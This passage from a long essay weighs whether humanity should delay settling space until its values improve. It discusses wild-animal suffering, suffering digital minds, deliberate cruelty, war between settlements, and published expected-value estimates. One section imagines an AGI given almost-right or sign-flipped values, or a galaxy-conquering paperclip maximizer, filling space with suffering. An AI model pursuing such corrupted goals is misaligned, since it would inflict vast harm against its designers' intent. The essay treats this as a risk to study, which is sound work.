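| Share of the harm called off (s) | W = 1 | W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A third | 0.43 | −0.17 |
| 9 percent | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| None | 0.40 | −0.50 |

At equal stakes, the objection removes most of the gain from waiting, but waiting is still better. Even if the people in charge called off only 9 percent of the disasters, waiting would gain about 0.009, more than 10,000 times the loss from the delay. The gain would equal the loss if they called off only 8 in a million.

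The objection is much stronger when W is 10. Waiting is still better than launching now, but leaving the decision to later generations is worse than never launching unless they would prevent more than half of the harm by choosing not to launch. If they wouldn't, a generation that could stop anyone from ever launching would have a reason to do so. It would need a way to bind its successors for as long as they could build ships, and without one it could only leave the choice to them.

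These figures assume that careless successors would launch with the same odds as people today. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option to stay at home is very unlikely to do harm in itself, because people who hold back for altruistic reasons are unlikely to do so exactly when expansion would be good. That seems right, but a civilization that waits also leaves its successors the option to launch, and they may have worse values. Another reader of the forum post writes that the argument works best when the person who values the option will also exercise it, and expects that humanity as a whole would often choose the opposite.

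Very small changes for the worse would reverse the result. At equal stakes, preventing 9 percent of the harm lowers the chance of a bad expansion from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. If worse successors raised that chance again by more than 0.9 percentage points, launching now would be better.

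## How expansion could spread vast suffering

The last comparison used an arbitrary number for the harm done by a bad expansion (W). Whether W could be large depends on how an expansion would fill space with suffering when hardly anyone would want that.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik argues that settling space would probably increase total suffering even if humans stayed in control. His claim doesn't take happiness into account, so it could be true even if expansion were far better than nothing. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), Gottlieb similarly argues that any expansion that creates more beings creates more suffering, because almost every life contains some.

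### Wild animals on new planets

Some people want to spread life for its own sake. Tomasik quotes Marshall Savage, who wrote in *The Millennial Project* (1994) that humanity would commit "a crime of unutterable magnitude" if it refused to bring life to other stars. Savage was thinking of grass and flowers in sterile places, but settlers who shared his enthusiasm could overlook the animals, as the wilderness lovers described earlier do.

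Most wild animals die young because, in a stable population, each pair of parents leaves on average only two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs, on average 1,998 of the offspring die before breeding. Many die before they can feel anything, and nobody knows how much the rest suffer. But if such lives are bad on balance, every planet with wildlife adds billions of them in each generation, for as long as its star can support life.

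Settlers could terraform a planet by changing its air and temperature until Earth life can survive there, which would take at least thousands of years. They could also send out capsules of microbes and let them evolve, which is called directed panspermia. This would be easier than terraforming, and *The Case Against the Stars* (Caleb Peppiatt, 2026) classes it with von Neumann probes as effectively irreversible.

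Microbes do not suffer, as far as anyone knows, and on Earth animals took about three billion years to evolve from them. Animals might never evolve on a planet seeded with microbes, and a civilization that regretted seeding it would have a very long time to sterilize it, if anyone could still reach it. Sending microbe capsules might therefore be pointless rather than harmful, whereas settlers who brought animals could do harm immediately.

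Expansion could also relieve the suffering of wild animals. David Pearce has proposed "cosmic rescue missions" to planets where animals already live in misery. Tomasik doubts that these would make up for the harm expansion could cause, because nobody has found such planets, life there may feel nothing, and environmentalists would want to leave it alone. Planets that could support life may also far outnumber those that already do.

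Tomasik suspects that terraforming will hardly matter, because digital minds, which don't need air, should arrive long before anyone finishes terraforming a planet. But digital minds could also suffer as wild animals do. Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, considers the possibility that people will recreate nature inside computers, with digital animals that feel what predators and disease do to them.

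### Minds that nobody counts

Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and living things use only a little of that. Computers built around a star could use nearly all of its light. This is why Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost to delay rises so steeply once he includes minds on computers, but the same energy could power miserable minds instead.

A civilization might create such minds without meaning to. Tomasik imagines researchers who rerun evolution on vast numbers of simulated planets to estimate where aliens are likely to live. Military planners could also create them by forecasting a real war with a descendant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method used by many game-playing programs. It plays out many possible continuations from the current position and favours the moves that tend to do best. If the forecast were finely detailed, each continuation might contain simulated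 soldiers who feel their wounds.

Tomasik also worries about "suffering subroutines", small programs inside a larger system that learn from something resembling pain. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a program by rewarding some actions and penalizing others. Nobody knows whether a program can suffer when it is penalized, or how complex it would have to be. A civilization that wrongly decided its programs felt nothing might run them around every star it reached, and its expansion could be far worse than nothing. If it instead wrongly believed its programs were happy, it would fill its galaxies with computers that felt nothing, which would only be wasteful.

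Gottlieb compares this kind of harm to factory farming. Buyers want cheap meat, and most would happily do without the suffering. He is fairly hopeful, because raising chickens and cows in a space settlement would be impractical, so settlers would have good reason to perfect ways of growing meat without animals. That solution works because meat does not depend on an animal's pain. It might fail for a subroutine if the painful process does the useful work and a painless substitute needs more resources. Tomasik acknowledges that researchers might one day learn which physical processes amount to suffering and how to redesign them using few resources, and he expects that most people would then agree to do it.

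A civilization that expands before making that discovery would take its present habits with it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* raises this concern about artificial intelligence, warning that engineers who align powerful systems with our current values may lock in whatever those values overlook. The concern seems reasonable, since those values tolerate factory farming.

An expansion could contain a great deal of neglected suffering and still be better than nothing. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. If the citizens' happiness can outweigh the child's misery, Omelas is much better than nothing. In *Omelas and Space Colonization*, Tomasik expects a real expansion to contain far more suffering relative to happiness than Omelas does. A settlement that ran a thousand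 suffering programs for every contented citizen could easily be worse than an empty star system.

### Cruelty as an end or a tool

Some people would cause suffering on purpose. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that for thousands of years many religious believers have accepted eternal torment as a just punishment. If people with that belief could run minds on computers, they could inflict the punishment themselves instead of leaving it to God, and the smallest stars would last long enough to power the computers for trillions of years.

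If they are wrong about justice, they have made a value error that long reflection might correct. Tomasik thinks traditional religious beliefs will probably keep declining as education spreads. But he has also seen modern progressives enjoy the misfortunes of political opponents, and a sadist does not mistakenly believe that suffering is good for the victim.

The distance between star systems makes cruelty harder to stop. If MacAskill and Assadi are right that a group could defend its star system against a much richer attacker, a settlement that tortures its prisoners could hold off anyone who came to free them.

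A few such places would not necessarily make the whole expansion worse than nothing. If one star system in a thousand became a prison of this kind and all the others were good, the prison would have to do more than 999 times as much harm as an ordinary system does good to outweigh them. That is possible, since deliberately designed suffering can be much more intense than accidental suffering, but it would be hard to reach that level.

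One settlement might also threaten to create billions of tormented minds unless another gives it resources. The threat can work only if the second settlement cares about those minds, so compassion makes a civilization easier to blackmail. The second settlement must also believe the threat, which gives the first a reason to build machines that will carry it out automatically. If the second then refuses, the machines create the tormented minds even though neither side wanted this.

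### Almost the right values

Tomasik's essay is mainly about "near misses", in which people try to give an artificial general intelligence (AGI) human values and get them almost right. An AGI that values minds would create enormous numbers of them, and if it misunderstood their welfare, they might all be miserable. The usual contrast is with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AGI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It would waste the universe, but it would have no reason to create minds for their own sake.

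In the milder of Tomasik's two examples, people ask an AGI to fill space with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy brain is slightly wrong. As a result, the creatures it makes on every world it reaches suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

The other example is deliberately extreme. Suppose the AGI's task is to maximize V, a formula that scores every outcome by how good it is. If a cosmic ray changes V to −V in its memory, the AGI will pursue the worst outcome instead, and the more accurately people have described what is good, the worse the result will be. Engineers can guard against this with memory that corrects its own errors, or by having several teams write V independently. People make sign errors too. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign called a hackers' email "legitimate" when, by his own account, he meant to type "illegitimate". The hackers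 got into the campaign chairman's account, which they might not have done if the aide had typed gibberish.

Better values therefore do not always reduce the risk. Tomasik compares the danger to the Laffer curve, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of zero or 100 percent and the most somewhere in between. Likewise, an AGI with no trace of human values or with exactly the right ones cannot be a near miss, so this danger peaks somewhere between the two.

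A civilization that studies ethics before launching could face the same problem. Suppose its studies turn five expansions that would have been worthless into four good ones and one bad one. If the bad one is more than four times as bad as each good one is good, the studies have made the civilization's prospects worse. It might have to study for much longer before its prospects were better than when it began.

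Giving an AGI the goal of reducing something rare is dangerous because the AGI could create far more of it if the goal were reversed than it could remove otherwise. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that it is possible to create. An AGI that aims to reduce suffering can remove at most that millionth, but with its goal reversed it could create nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is greater than one in a million, giving the AGI this goal does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and suspects that human concern about suffering is still useful, especially among people who might study puzzles like this one.

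He is also unsure that an AGI with nearly human values would be worse than one with wholly alien values. Wholly alien values might lead to no suffering, but nobody can count on that. A paperclip maximizer clever enough to take over a galaxy would want to do science, which could include experiments on sentient creatures, and it might need armies of sentient robots to run its factories. It would have no scruples about making any of them suffer. An AGI with nearly human values might at least know to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive.

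Near misses can happen without machines. People in some Buddhist communities buy captive animals to free them, and dealers now trap animals to sell to them. Some of the animals die, and hunters recapture others soon after their release. None of this would happen if the buyers did not care about animals. Tomasik still thinks human values are less likely than a machine's to drift into outright disaster, because all human brains are built alike and share basic instincts.

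### War between settlements

Torres's case for delay does not depend on anyone having the wrong values. It starts with the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would fight to get scarce resources, to protect themselves, and to earn a reputation that deters attackers. His remedy was a ruler, the Leviathan, strong enough to keep the peace.

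In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres argues that nothing could play this role among the stars. Settlers would adapt to different worlds and redesign their bodies and brains until they became separate species, with different emotions and perhaps no common language. Some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each species would find it hard to tell whether its neighbours' weapons were for defence, so it would arm itself, and its neighbours would see that as a threat. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when all sides want peace.

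A common government would respond too slowly to help. A message to Gliese 581, a fairly near star, takes about 20 years, and a ship at a quarter of light speed takes about 80. Torres compares this to police arriving three weeks after a robbery. Deterrence would be unreliable too, because a victim with a vast number of possible enemies might never learn which one had attacked, and a new weapon could destroy a civilization before it could strike back. A peaceful settlement might then attack first, for fear of what a neighbour could do later. Some scholars think that democracies, or trading partners, tend not to fight each other, but Torres sees no guarantee that distant settlements would be democratic or have anything to trade.

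In Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument step by step and interprets its conclusion modestly. If peace after settlement requires a Leviathan and no Leviathan is possible, then nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, but this doesn't show that one is likely.

Even a likely war would not automatically make expansion worse than nothing. Torres argues in Nautilus that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely, but annihilation would only reduce the value of everything afterwards to zero. For the whole expansion to be worse than nothing, people would have to live bad lives for a long time. Torres does expect them to live in constant fear between wars, but much of the world lived with some fear of nuclear war for decades, and most of those lives were presumably still worth living. War looks far more dangerous if armies can simulate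 digital minds by the billion or hold them hostage.

JordanStone worries about the number of settlements because any one of them might be able to destroy a galactic civilization. It might do so by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light. JordanStone puts the chance that this is physically possible at 50 percent. If it is, and each of 10,000 settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it per century, there would be about a 95 percent chance of this happening within 30,000 years. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering across the galaxy.

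The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres's article, goes further. According to Centauri Dreams' review of his book *Dark Skies* (2020), he would prohibit colonizing space and exploiting its resources, but keep satellites and projects that protect the Earth. Gottlieb lists six dangers that Deudney sees in expansion, including totalitarian rule, weaker restraints on dangerous technology, and descendants who become alien to us. Most of these dangers could arise within the solar system, before any launch in the sense used here.

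Deudney gives the example that equipment for steering asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Gottlieb answers that bases across the solar system would also catch natural asteroids sooner, so the total risk might fall. But the traditional estimate of the risk that a natural asteroid wipes out humanity is only about one in 100 million per year, so even perfect protection could not make up for a larger chance of deliberate attack.

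### How much of the war argument survives

The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018) replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He calls Torres's paper the best argument against space colonization, but thinks its Hobbesian picture is badly flawed.

Danaher's case is most convincing on wars over resources. He argues that isolated settlements with no shared resources have less to fight about than people crowded together on Earth. Anyone who wanted more would also have billions of undefended stars in the galaxy to choose from. Invasion would be difficult too, because a fleet must stop when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes an analysis explaining that the ships must carry their braking fuel, which the attacker must also accelerate. If stopping one tonne of ship takes nine tonnes of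 fuel, the attacker must launch ten tonnes instead of one.

Fear is harder to dismiss as a motive for attack, because a settlement that only wants to eliminate a threat doesn't need to capture anything, and its projectiles don't need to slow down on arrival. Torres's argument needs only weapons that can destroy a neighbour, so it doesn't depend on the galaxy-destroying weapons that Torres also describes. Ćirković rules those out, calculating that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy.

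Ćirković also argues that Torres's "posthumans" are too much like us. He says aggression and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, and beings that copy and redesign their own minds should leave them behind. This may be true of individuals, but it is less convincing for whole settlements, because those that spread fastest will occupy the most space. Ćirković relies on the same reasoning elsewhere in the paper, where he says that a civilization devoted to building spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its own values. Nor does a security dilemma require aggressive instincts, since it can arise between any parties that want to survive and cannot verify one another's intentions.

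Torres's argument about governing at a distance is stronger than Ćirković's. Ćirković accepts that delays of thousands of years could cause trouble, but considers delays of years or decades comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests a limit of about three months for a one-way message. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so a message would take about 17 times as long as that. Mars is well within the limit, so Ćirković is right that Torres's argument gives little reason to oppose a Martian colony.

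Ćirković's most serious charge is that arguments against diversity invite tyranny. He argues that people on Earth will also diverge as they redesign themselves, and that they can reach their enemies far more easily than settlers scattered across space could. If diversity leads to war, the same reasoning would justify suppressing it on Earth, by force if necessary, and he points out that many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. Torres can reply that the danger comes from diversity combined with distance, and that on Earth a common law can keep the peace among very different people. That answers the charge in principle, but somebody would still have to stop every group that wanted to leave, possibly for thousands of years, and it is hard to see how without a great deal of coercion.

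Finally, Ćirković warns that if humanity stays at home, an alien species may settle the galaxy instead and be crueller. Tomasik calculates when this risk would be a reason to expand, counting only suffering. If human expansion would cause half as much suffering as alien expansion, humans should expand if there is more than a 50 percent chance that aliens otherwise would. But if there is also a 50 percent chance that human expansion stops being guided by humane values and becomes as bad as alien expansion, the chance that aliens would otherwise expand must be above 75 percent. If a civilization plans to wait only 10,000 years, the relevant chance is that aliens arrive within that time, which is presumably far smaller.

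### What settling values first could fix

Nearly every route to vast suffering combines mistakes that reflection might correct with pressures that would remain after everyone had seen the mistake:

| Source of suffering | What better values could prevent | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Spreading nature without regard to how animals fare | Dissenting groups that do it anyway |
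| Uncounted minds | Mistakes about which programs can suffer | Competitive pressure to use painful programs that work better |
| Cruelty | Punishments that people wrongly think just | Sadism, and threats made for gain |
| Near misses | Mistakes about what makes a life good | Faults in building the right values into machines |
| War | Crusades for mistaken beliefs | Fear, distance and the lack of a common government |

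Competition can also eliminate values that a civilization has already settled on. Tomasik cites a scenario from Bostrom in which agents that care about leisure and friendship lose out to agents that care only about winning. If settlements compete in this way, their original values may not last.

Waiting does not by itself solve the problem of distance, because the speed of light will be the same in 10,000 years. If settlement leads to war, delay postpones the war, which Torres is right to welcome, but the civilization that eventually launches will face the same problem. Before launching, it could use the time to work out rules that would bind settlers, or to ensure that only one group ever launches. That would take political and engineering work, which a civilization could finish its moral philosophy without starting.

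The difference matters most when the possible harm is large. In the earlier example with W at 10, the chance of a bad expansion had to fall from 10 percent to below 5 percent before launching was worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that value errors account for 4 of those 10 percentage points, and distance and competition account for the other 6. If a civilization corrected every value error but turned none of the avoided disasters into good expansions, launching would still have an expected value of −0.1. The civilization would have to reduce the risk by more than one further percentage point by other means for launching to be worthwhile.

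## Whether expansion would be better than nothing on balance

Delaying a launch loses value only if the launch's expected value (E) is positive. In the earlier examples, whether E was positive or negative depended on made-up numbers. Several writers have tried to work out whether E is positive for humanity's actual future, and they disagree even when suffering gets no extra weight.

Most estimates address a slightly different question, whether it would be good for humanity to survive. The answers should be close, because humanity would create vastly more minds if it settled space than if it stayed on Earth. But these estimates average over all the ways our descendants might expand, including after long reflection, so they probably overstate how good it would be to launch under present values.

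### Copying today's world across space

Brauner and Grosse-Holz start with a crude forecast in which settlers spread today's world, including its animals. Most humans say they are fairly content. But for every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Farmed animals probably have bad lives on average. Wild animals may too, though that is much less clear.

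The total then depends on how much each animal counts. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the copied world is better than nothing if beings count in proportion to their number of neurons, and worse than nothing if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much as the human under the first rule and a thousandth as much under the second. Small wild animals are so numerous that this difference reverses the result.

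In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik weights suffering by the number of neurons raised to the power of 2/5, which makes a human's suffering about 240 times as bad as a fruit fly's. If the weight were directly proportional to the number of neurons, it would be roughly 900,000 times as bad. He says his intuitions about the exponent change a lot over time. Nobody knows how to test which exponent is right, so a forecast that depends on this weighting gives little reason to expect expansion to be either better or worse than nothing.

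### Happiness on purpose, suffering by accident

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make their main argument without assuming that the future will resemble the present. Descendants who can settle space will have powerful tools, so the future will depend largely on what they want for others. They might want what we would want after careful reflection, or things we would find neutral, like covering planets with temples, or exactly what we would consider bad.

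Descendants who think about ethics at all will have more time, knowledge and intelligence for it than we do, so their conclusions should overlap somewhat with the ones we would reach. If their values drift instead, those values could end up almost anywhere, and very few of the possibilities are the exact opposite of ours. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect many more resources to go towards creating happiness than creating suffering for its own sake.

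They think this could outweigh a lot of accidental suffering, because a mind designed to be happy should produce much more welfare per unit of energy than a mind designed to do a job. Suppose a civilization spends 1 percent of its energy on blissful minds and 99 percent on working minds. If each unit of energy produces 1,000 units of happiness in the blissful minds and 5 units of suffering in the working minds, there is about twice as much happiness as suffering. If the working minds suffer more than about twice as much, the total falls below zero.

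Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that expansion is worse than nothing in expectation only on views that give fairly strong priority to preventing bad things. They call expansion positive on a majority of the views they consider, but not an overwhelming majority. They are unsure how working minds would feel by default and whether intended effects would outweigh side effects. In the example just given, those two unknowns determine whether expansion is better or worse than nothing.

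### DiGiovanni's reply

Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, thinks this case leaves out many relevant arguments, and cites DiGiovanni's 2021 rebuttal. DiGiovanni argues only that the case for human survival being good is not robust, not that survival would be bad.

Part of the disagreement is moral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add up welfare across beings, so enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. DiGiovanni rejects this but accepts that preventing extinction is probably good if happiness is the only thing of value and suffering does not count for much more. On that view, the two sides largely agree about whether preventing extinction is good or bad.

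DiGiovanni's other objections concern what our descendants will be like. They may well understand ethics better than we do, but they could still do more harm than good. Someone in 1921 who predicted that moral progress would prevent any large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to spread. The civilizations that last and spread will also tend to be those that value survival and expansion. Such civilizations may judge existence too favourably, and further reflection might not correct this.

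Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect powerful agents to cooperate, since cooperation usually benefits everyone. DiGiovanni answers that rational agents can miss out on enormous gains from trade, for several reasons known from game theory. Cooperation also doesn't help minds that have nothing to trade. People have treated animals and other people terribly for modest conveniences, and a civilization could treat its programs the same way.

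One objection is that good things may be harder to make than bad ones. Many people think a good life needs other things besides pleasure, perhaps friendship, knowledge, freedom and contact with the real world, while intense pain needs none of these to be bad. If a good life needs ten such things, and a civilization has an independent 80 percent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right is only about 11 percent. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure may be good, though not very good, while a world containing only intense pain is vastly worse than nothing.

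This objection doesn't apply to someone who thinks only pleasure matters, because they would consider the mindless world excellent. For everyone else, it means that a good expansion (B) is less valuable, while a bad one (W) is just as harmful. In the earlier example, with a 50 percent chance of a good expansion and a 10 percent chance of an equally large harm, E was 0.4. If the good expansion were only a fifth as valuable, E would be zero.

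### Anthis's list

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, surveys 23 arguments about the expected value of human expansion. Six support a positive value, six support a negative one, and the other eleven could support either.

Historical progress is one of the strongest reasons to think expansion would be better than nothing. Violence, oppression, disease and poverty have declined, at least for humans. But the beings who benefited were not much like the animals and digital minds that could make up most of a future population, and surveys show little change in Americans' happiness since 1972. Some moral progress also brought economic benefits, since giving people rights can enlarge the supply of labour, but treating digital minds well may bring no such benefit.

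Anthis also asks whether the beings who can suffer will be able to protect themselves. If they can, they will leave bad situations or prevent them, which is a strong reason for optimism. If most future minds are small programs that someone else created and controls, they will depend on that person's goodwill.

The same facts can be used to argue that expansion would be better than nothing or worse. For example, nobody runs a factory farm to make chickens miserable, which suggests that people generally mean well and that their intentions will lead to good as they gain more control over the world. But people could stop factory farming and choose not to, which suggests that meaning well is not enough. Anthis warns against counting such evidence twice.

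Anthis scored each argument and combined the scores in several ways, also using other people's estimates. The total was highly negative about 30 percent of the time, weakly negative 40 percent, weakly positive 30 percent, and almost never highly positive. These percentages are shares of the calculations, so they do not mean that expansion has a 70 percent chance of turning out badly. Anthis advises treating all such estimates with great skepticism.

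A list this long makes it harder to overlook something important, but adding up the scores is a poor way to estimate E. Many of the arguments overlap, and a few extreme futures could matter more than all the ordinary ones combined. Anthis cautiously concludes that the expected value is not highly positive and that humanity should make sure its future is worth living in before it colonizes the universe.

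### Pleasure and pain per joule

How W compares with B depends partly on how much happiness or suffering a given amount of energy can produce. Writers on this topic use "hedonium" for matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible and "dolorium" for matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. In a 2012 blog post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked whether the two would be equally efficient. According to Knutsson (2017), who wrote a reply to the post, Shulman answered that a joule could produce as many units of pleasure as of pain.

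Few people would accept a day of the worst torture in exchange for a day of the greatest pleasure, which suggests that the worst pains are stronger than the best pleasures. Evolution may explain why. An animal that misses a meal can usually find another, but one that ignores a predator may lose every future chance to breed, so natural selection would tend to make the worst pains stronger. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that designed minds would not be under this pressure. Engineers might therefore be able to create pleasures as intense as any agony, even though no animal has ever felt them.

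This is a good reason not to treat human experience as a limit, but it doesn't show that the limits for pleasure and pain are equal. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises the possibility that we are moved mainly by the wish to satisfy bothersome needs. If so, the best possible state may be complete contentment, in which case no amount of engineering could create a pleasure great enough to match the worst pain.

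Another problem is that saying a pleasure is as intense as a pain requires a scale that measures both, and Anthis doubts that a natural one exists. If people match pleasures with pains by asking which trades they would accept, the comparison already includes a moral judgement. Two people could then agree about everything that happens in a computer and still disagree about whether it produces pleasure as efficiently as pain.

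Even perfect symmetry would not make W equal to B, because the two expansions might use different shares of their energy for happiness and suffering:

| Energy a good expansion turns into happiness | Energy a bad expansion turns into suffering | W compared with B, if pleasure and pain are equally efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | equal |
| 50% | 5% | a tenth |
| 1% | 5% | five times |

With the earlier probabilities, launching becomes a bad bet once W is more than five times B. In the middle row, where suffering is a by-product of other work, this happens only if a joule of suffering is more than 50 times as bad as a joule of happiness is good. In the last row, the good civilization spends nearly all its energy on things like buildings, travel and scenery, and E falls to zero even if a joule of suffering is only as bad as a joule of happiness is good.

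The balance also depends on how much suffering agents could deliberately create with a given amount of resources, compared with happiness. Elsewhere in their article, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to goals we would endorse as to directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni thinks one should assume at most 10 times as many. If all these resources went into creating happiness and suffering respectively, the happiness would outweigh the suffering unless a joule spent on suffering did more than 40 times as much harm as a joule spent on happiness did good. With DiGiovanni's maximum, the threshold would be 10 times.

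A civilization might be able to learn more about the size of W relative to B before it launches. Suppose it thinks W is equally likely to be the same size as B or ten times as large. The expected value of launching is 0.4 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, for an average of −0.05. If it learned only which case was true, and not whether its own expansion would go well, it could launch in the first case and stay home in the second, for an expected value of 0.2.

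### What people have put numbers on

Around 2015, Tomasik published his probabilities for a list of claims, giving 71 percent to the claim that human-inspired colonization of space "will cause net suffering if it happens". In *My beliefs*, Stafforini gave the same claim 1 percent. He had copied the list, deleted Tomasik's answers and put the rows in alphabetical order so that those answers would not influence him.

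Much of the gap came from different readings of "net suffering". Stafforini, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, took it to mean more suffering than happiness. He thought this very unlikely because he expected the agents who shape the future to strongly prefer happiness and to have driven most other sentient species extinct. He also considered that Tomasik might mean more suffering than there was before colonization, an outcome he thought 99 percent likely.

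Tomasik later reworded the claim to make clear he meant that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. When asked about the balance of suffering and happiness, he gave a figure slightly below 50 percent, using the weights of a typical classical utilitarian, who counts the two equally. He saw little reason to expect a random collection of minds to contain more of one than the other.

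| Who | When | Claim about human-inspired colonization | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | around 2015 | It causes more suffering than it prevents | 71% |
| Tomasik | latest version of his list | It causes more suffering than it prevents | 72% |
| Tomasik | in a later discussion | It creates more suffering than happiness | slightly below 50% |
| Stafforini | around 2015 | It creates more suffering than happiness | 1% |
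| Stafforini | around 2015 | It leads to more suffering than before | 99% |
| Stafforini, in *My beliefs, updated* | November 2020 | It "will cause net suffering" | 10% |

For someone who counts suffering and happiness equally, only the answers about both together bear directly on whether expansion is better than nothing. Even those answers are not enough to tell whether E is positive or negative, because E also depends on how good or bad the outcomes are. If every expansion that isn't bad is equally good, a 1 percent chance of a bad one makes E negative only if the bad one is more than 99 times as bad as a good one is good. At 10 percent, the threshold is 9 times, so Stafforini's revision matters a great deal, although he still thinks a bad outcome unlikely. At just under 50 percent, the bad one needs to be only slightly worse than a good one is good. Tomasik has suggested, however, that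 a few very good or very bad futures may dominate the expected value, and that the very good ones are plausibly more likely.

Five people who wrote a joint critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz as an exercise ended it with their own probabilities that preventing human extinction is good in expectation. Three of them gave 85 percent, 55 percent (assuming classical utilitarianism) and 50 percent. A fourth gave 95 percent for preventing extinction by AI and 75 percent for preventing it by other means. The fifth gave 30 percent for pressing a button that lowers the risk of extinction and changes nothing else, but 75 percent for actual efforts to lower it, mainly because AI safety work also reduces the risk of vast suffering. The 30 percent is more relevant here because the choice about launching concerns expansion itself, not the side effects of safety work.

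None of these estimates rests on a record of successful predictions, because no one has observed a civilization settling space. Tomasik describes most of his as quick intuitive guesses. The estimates also come from a small group of people who read and respond to one another, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates. They are still useful for checking how much a plan depends on optimism. Anyone who wants to launch now because E is clearly positive needs to explain why informed people put the chance that suffering will exceed happiness, weighting the two equally, anywhere from 1 percent to nearly 50 percent.

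### Fractions of the best future

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares the future with the best that humanity could feasibly achieve, meaning a future better than 99.99 percent of the possibilities. He thinks humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future would then be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80 and 10 percent, preventing every such catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 percent of the best, a gain of 2 percent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much.

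Very different sets of possible futures can produce the same positive average of 10 percent. Every future might be a tenth as good as the best. Or there might be a 20 percent chance of the best future, a 10 percent chance of one as bad as the best is good, and a 70 percent chance of one worth nothing. In the second case, a civilization that could recognize and call off the bad expansions would double its expected value. In the first case, there would be no bad expansions to call off, so waiting would be worthwhile only if it improved the good ones enough to make up for the delay.

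*Better Futures* does not try to settle which case is closer to the truth. MacAskill says that the series is about improving good futures, and that preventing vast suffering might still be the top priority, depending on one's values and on how much anyone can do about it. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of its essays with him, said in 2026 that they left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely. Their low estimate of how good the future will be is therefore not evidence that a bad expansion (q) is improbable.

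MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones. But in draft work on moral uncertainty, he estimates that bad things like suffering should count roughly 4 to 10 times as much as good things like happiness. In the example where a good expansion is five times as likely as an equally large bad one, multiplying the harm by 4 lowers E from 0.4 to 0.1, and by 10 lowers it to −0.5.

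## Giving suffering more weight than happiness

Some other philosophers give suffering much more weight than MacAskill, whose range is 4 to 10. A suffering-focused view gives reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness, or absolute priority over it. Someone who holds a strong version may think a civilization should never launch, however long it studies ethics first.

Ord sorts these views by strength in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. On the mildest view, happiness and suffering both matter, but suffering counts k times as much, where k is a finite number above 1. On a threshold view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. On the purest form of negative utilitarianism, only suffering counts, and happiness matters only if it reduces suffering.

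Ord rejects them all and writes that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several who have come close, including J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian". Many people with suffering-focused views are not utilitarians. In an introduction to the subject, Knutsson and Vinding describe views that put reducing suffering first but also recognize rights and duties, such as respect for people's lives and autonomy.

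### Why suffering might matter more

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes a traveller choosing between two planets. One is empty, and the traveller could create a million happy beings there. The other has a thousand miserable inhabitants, whom the traveller could make happy instead. Many people would help the thousand. This might only show that they care more about beings who already exist, but most people would also refuse to create a million miserable beings to keep a thousand existing ones happy. People therefore seem to care much more about the suffering of possible beings than about their happiness. This matters for space expansion because nearly everyone it affects would be a new being.

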